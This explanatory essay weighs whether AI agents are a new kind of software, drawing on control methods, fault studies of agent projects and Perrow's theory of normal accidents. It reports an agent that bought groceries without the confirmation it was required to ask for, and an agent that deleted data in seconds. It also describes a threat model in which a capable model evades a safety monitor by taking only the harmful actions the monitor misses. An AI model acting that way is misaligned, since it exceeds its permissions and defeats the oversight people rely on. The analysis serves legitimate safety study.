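Only some AI systems weaken all five supports. A spam filter with frozen weights has no written rule for what counts as spam, but it stays the same from day to day, and its user can check the spam folder for mistakes. A chatbot without tools or memory handles a much wider range of tasks than the filter. Weakening all five supports takes an agent with a general model, several kinds of input, a lasting memory and few actions that need approval, and developers choose whether to build one.

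Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many methods for controlling ordinary systems work equally well for AI. They think people focus too much on the extremes of trusting a model's training and having a person approve every action, when engineers have many options in between. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement crosses a limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend formal verification and making actions reversible. None of these methods requires anyone to understand why the model behaves as it does.

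These methods are better at limiting damage than at checking that the work is right. A circuit breaker requires a measurable limit, and a fail-safe requires a safe state. Both are easier to define for a stock exchange than for an agent halfway through negotiating a contract. Neither would stop an assistant from giving well-written but bad legal advice.

Reliability engineers are extending their methods to cover some of this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring the whole course of a task as well as its result. For systems that act or keep a memory, it adds recoverability and governability to the usual qualities. It also warns that averages are misleading because most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose that of 1,000 failures, 999 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010, but a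 team that examines 100 of them has a 90% chance of seeing only $10 failures and estimating the average at $10. Insurers have long dealt with losses like these, so the difficulty is not unique to AI.

### A failure that needs two properties

In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery. Rabanser and colleagues include the purchase among their examples of agents failing in use, because Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying and did not.

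This failure needed both learned behaviour and autonomy. A conventional program that reorders eggs every week also buys without asking, but it buys only what its user chose. A chatbot could have misunderstood the request in the same way, but at worst it would have given a poor recommendation.

The two properties multiply each other's risks. Suppose a script does the wrong thing in 1 run out of 10,000 and nobody checks it, so it causes harm once in 10,000 runs. Suppose also that a chatbot gives bad advice 2% of the time, and that its user acts on bad advice without noticing in 0.5% of those cases. It then causes harm with probability

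0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001,

which is also once in 10,000. An agent that makes the chatbot's mistakes and acts as freely as the script causes harm in 2% of its jobs, or 200 times as often as either. Combining familiar properties can therefore produce a far more dangerous system than any of the older examples. The same arithmetic also works in the other direction. A confirmation step that stops 95% of the agent's mistakes cuts the harm from 2% to 0.1%.

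Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe a similar process, in which a model makes something up, makes an incorrect tool call based on it, and carries the result into later steps. They list five features that distinguish agents from conventional machine learning. Agents act over many steps, access outside systems, work for long stretches between human checks, interact with other agents and meet situations their designers did not anticipate. All five features are matters of degree, as is part of their definition of agentic AI, which requires people to check a system "substantially" less often than it acts.

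### The faults in 40 agent projects

If agents failed in a fundamentally new way, their bug reports might look unfamiliar. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined such reports in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular projects related to AI agents, and kept 40 after excluding those not written in Python and checking the rest by hand. Keyword searches and a filter based on GPT-4.1 left 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes. The researchers drew a random sample of 385 from these, keeping each type of project in proportion, and identified the faults, symptoms and root causes.

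The most common root cause was a data schema mismatch, in which one component passes on data in a form that the next is not built to handle. This accounted for 101 of the 361 causes counted (28.0%). Dependency drift, in which a change in outside software breaks a project that relies on it, accounted for another 79 (21.9%). Difficulties in managing an agent's stored state made up 14.1%, unstable interfaces to models 11.6%, and poor error handling 8.0%.

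Many of the causes of agent failure that Shah and colleagues describe would have been familiar to a programmer in the 1990s, although they conclude that agents' failures "differ fundamentally from those in traditional software systems". One project failed to install on Windows because it required a library that did not support Windows. Another crashed because a function returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values. Of the faults they classified by location, 155 were in infrastructure and 86 were in reasoning and control. Even the reasoning and control faults include a wrong file path and a faulty counter.

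They argue for a fundamental difference mainly on the grounds that a language model produces variable output while the programs around it require strict formats, so every agent has a boundary where mismatches are likely. This is a fair point, although programmers have always had to handle unpredictable input from people and networks. The study also has no comparison group. To know whether 28% is unusually high, someone would have to apply the same method to 40 non-AI projects.

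Some symptoms were more reliable guides to their causes than others. Dependency drift was the cause in 26 of 28 installation failures. When an agent behaved strangely, the most common cause was the management of its stored state, but this accounted for only 12 of 24 cases. Shah and colleagues point out that these patterns of co-occurrence do not prove causation.

### How bug reports shape the result

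Bug reports may make agents look more like ordinary software than they are. A failure usually enters such a sample only if someone notices it, reports it and closes the report with a fix. Shah and colleagues also excluded problems that nobody could reproduce, treating them as noise. This is sensible in a study of confirmed faults, but it removes many of the erratic failures most characteristic of language models. Of the 385 records, 234 came from frameworks, which are kits for building agents, and only 37 came from finished applications.

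A sample of faults that developers reported and fixed could greatly overstate the share caused by code. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times, 200 times because of faulty code and 800 times because the model misjudged something. If developers report and fix half of the code failures but only 2% of the misjudgements, the sample will contain 100 code failures and 16 misjudgements. Code will then account for 86% of the sample, although it caused only 20% of the failures. Such a sample also counts each fault once, however many users it affected.

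Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, and 84% indicated that the classification broadly covered the faults they had met. But some who commented on gaps described answers that look correct but are logically wrong. Others described agents that misinterpret each other's messages or keep calling a service after finishing the job. All of these failures can occur without an error message.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from records of what agents did at each step and arrived at a very different list. Seven of their ten types of failure concern reasoning or control, such as overlooking earlier information, disregarding instructions or stopping too soon. The other three concern actions and are closer to ordinary bugs. The list does not establish how common each type is.

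These failures were also hard to trace. When Bi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the records and asked it to identify the cause, it was right about 18% of the time. Their own method, which first turns the record into a graph of linked steps, located the decisive step in 25 to 78% of failures in automatically generated agent systems and 22 to 34% of failures in hand-built ones. These results come from models about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

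An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program, and the two studies mostly observed different parts. The model's failures are more likely to be new than the program's, which are familiar, but a bug tracker is a poor place to look for them.

### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures combine to cause accidents. He compared systems by how complex they are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly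 simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Perrow's theory suggests how differences of degree could add up to something like a difference of kind. Complexity and coupling both vary by degree, but in a system with a lot of both, another safety device can make the system less safe, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest. At Tempe, for example, Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

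Many agents are complex and tightly coupled. Anything an agent reads may affect anything it does later, and its actions can take effect quickly, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Shah and colleagues found that many faults arise where independently changing parts meet, which also fits Perrow's account. But coupling is partly a design decision. Railway loosened it by delaying deletions for 48 hours, without changing the model.

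Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem both complex and tightly coupled but have had few serious accidents. They concluded that well-run organisations can do better than Perrow expected. Those organisations depended on long training and well-practised procedures, which are hard to maintain when the underlying AI model changes every few months.

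### Systems that do not work, and systems that act

Much of the harm from AI can be explained without a theory of complexity. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that many deployed AI systems do not work. According to the summary of their argument in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), some of these systems lack safety features or break when conditions change, and others are built for impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals by their appearance. On this view, asking whether AI is a new kind of thing can distract from the fact that a company has sold a defective product.

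Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis. It appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool was partly detecting that doctors were treating sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the error to a complex model with too many possible inputs. But it was also an ordinary mistake about which information would be available in time, and a person checking a list of the inputs might have caught it.

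Chan and colleagues are more concerned about systems that do work. They associate four characteristics with greater agency:

- the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective;
- it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases as a system combines more of these characteristics. Someone using a search engine for a literature review must still choose and read the papers, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so on this view they are autonomous but not agentic.

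Some researchers who think agency comes in degrees still distinguish the harm it can do from the harm of mistakes and bugs. A system that recommends videos and is rewarded for keeping people watching over many months has an incentive to change what its users want, and it could do so without any error in its code. In the older terms of faults and failures, however, the reward is a faulty specification because it leaves out something important, and faulty specifications have caused accidents for decades. The newer problem is that a learned system may satisfy a bad specification in a way no engineer would have thought of.

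In 2023, Chan and colleagues considered whether unreliability would keep agentic systems off the market and predicted that hype and investment would outweigh it. They were right about coding agents, which companies now use widely even though the agents still fail at many tasks. They also insist that the people who build and deploy a system remain responsible for it even if it is called agentic, just as an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who causes harm.

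### "Normal technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology is mainly about society. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. An entirely new kind of software could also spread this way, so their forecast does not settle whether AI differs from other software in kind or in degree. They accept an important part of the argument from assurance, writing that complex models make it hard to anticipate the conditions a system will meet in use. They expect this to keep AI out of the most dangerous jobs until the evidence improves.

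Their critics at the AI Futures Project, forecasters who expect much faster progress, doubt that people will wait. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. This is possible because the AI is general, so nobody has to install a separate tool for each task.

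The sharpest disagreement is about control. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary safeguards are valuable while AI is close to human ability or below it. It doubts they would stop a much more capable system that was trying to get around them, because ordinary security can usually assume that its own components are not working against it. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions when they happen by accident. If a model could identify the 1% that the monitor misses and took only those actions, the monitor would catch nothing. Redundant safeguards would fail in the same way, because their failures are far from independent when a system is looking for gaps.

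This would be a strong case for a difference of kind, but it describes a possible future system better than any current product. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rests mainly on their limited capabilities, so it would not extend to such a system.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two camps agree on. AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid progress written by some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best people. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Their remaining dispute is largely about when and how it might arrive. Both sides also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned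 and limit its power accordingly. Engineers have long assumed that programs contain bugs, but they don't give this advice about narrow tools such as spreadsheets.

The journalist Derek Thompson returned to the question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Thompson accepted their view of the economy but not of safety. He considered AI fundamentally different because it develops abilities that even its makers do not expect, and thought this could justify barring companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that automated tools were already far better than people at finding some kinds of security flaw, and that defenders eventually benefited from them. They would rather strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids against attack than restrict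 models that competitors can match within months.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is more persuasive about policy than about the nature of AI. The makers of the older security tools knew what the tools were for, but engineers can't specify or test for an ability that nobody has discovered. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt, so the slow spread of AI through the economy provides little protection against misuse.

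### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Engineers have already had to change their methods once, when software made identical backups much less useful. If that made software a different kind of component from a valve or a relay, there is a similar case for calling a learned model different in kind from hand-written software. The precedent is somewhat reassuring, because engineers developed new methods and kept the old ones where they still worked.

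A difference of degree can also have a threshold. If a person needs one minute to review each of an agent's requests, they can keep up with 50 an hour. At 70 an hour, the backlog grows by 10 every hour, and 80 requests are unread after an eight-hour day. The number of requests rose by only 40%, but the safeguard has stopped working. A second reviewer would restore it, so whether supervision of the same model fails in this way depends on the company as well as the technology.

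Engineers cannot read a leading language model's weights to extend test results to untested cases, and hiring more staff does not change this. This is the strongest candidate for a difference of kind, but even here the boundary is unclear. A logistic regression with five inputs also learns from data, yet a bank employee can read its weights and work out what it will do with any applicant. That becomes impossible somewhere between five weights and many billions, but no particular number marks the change.
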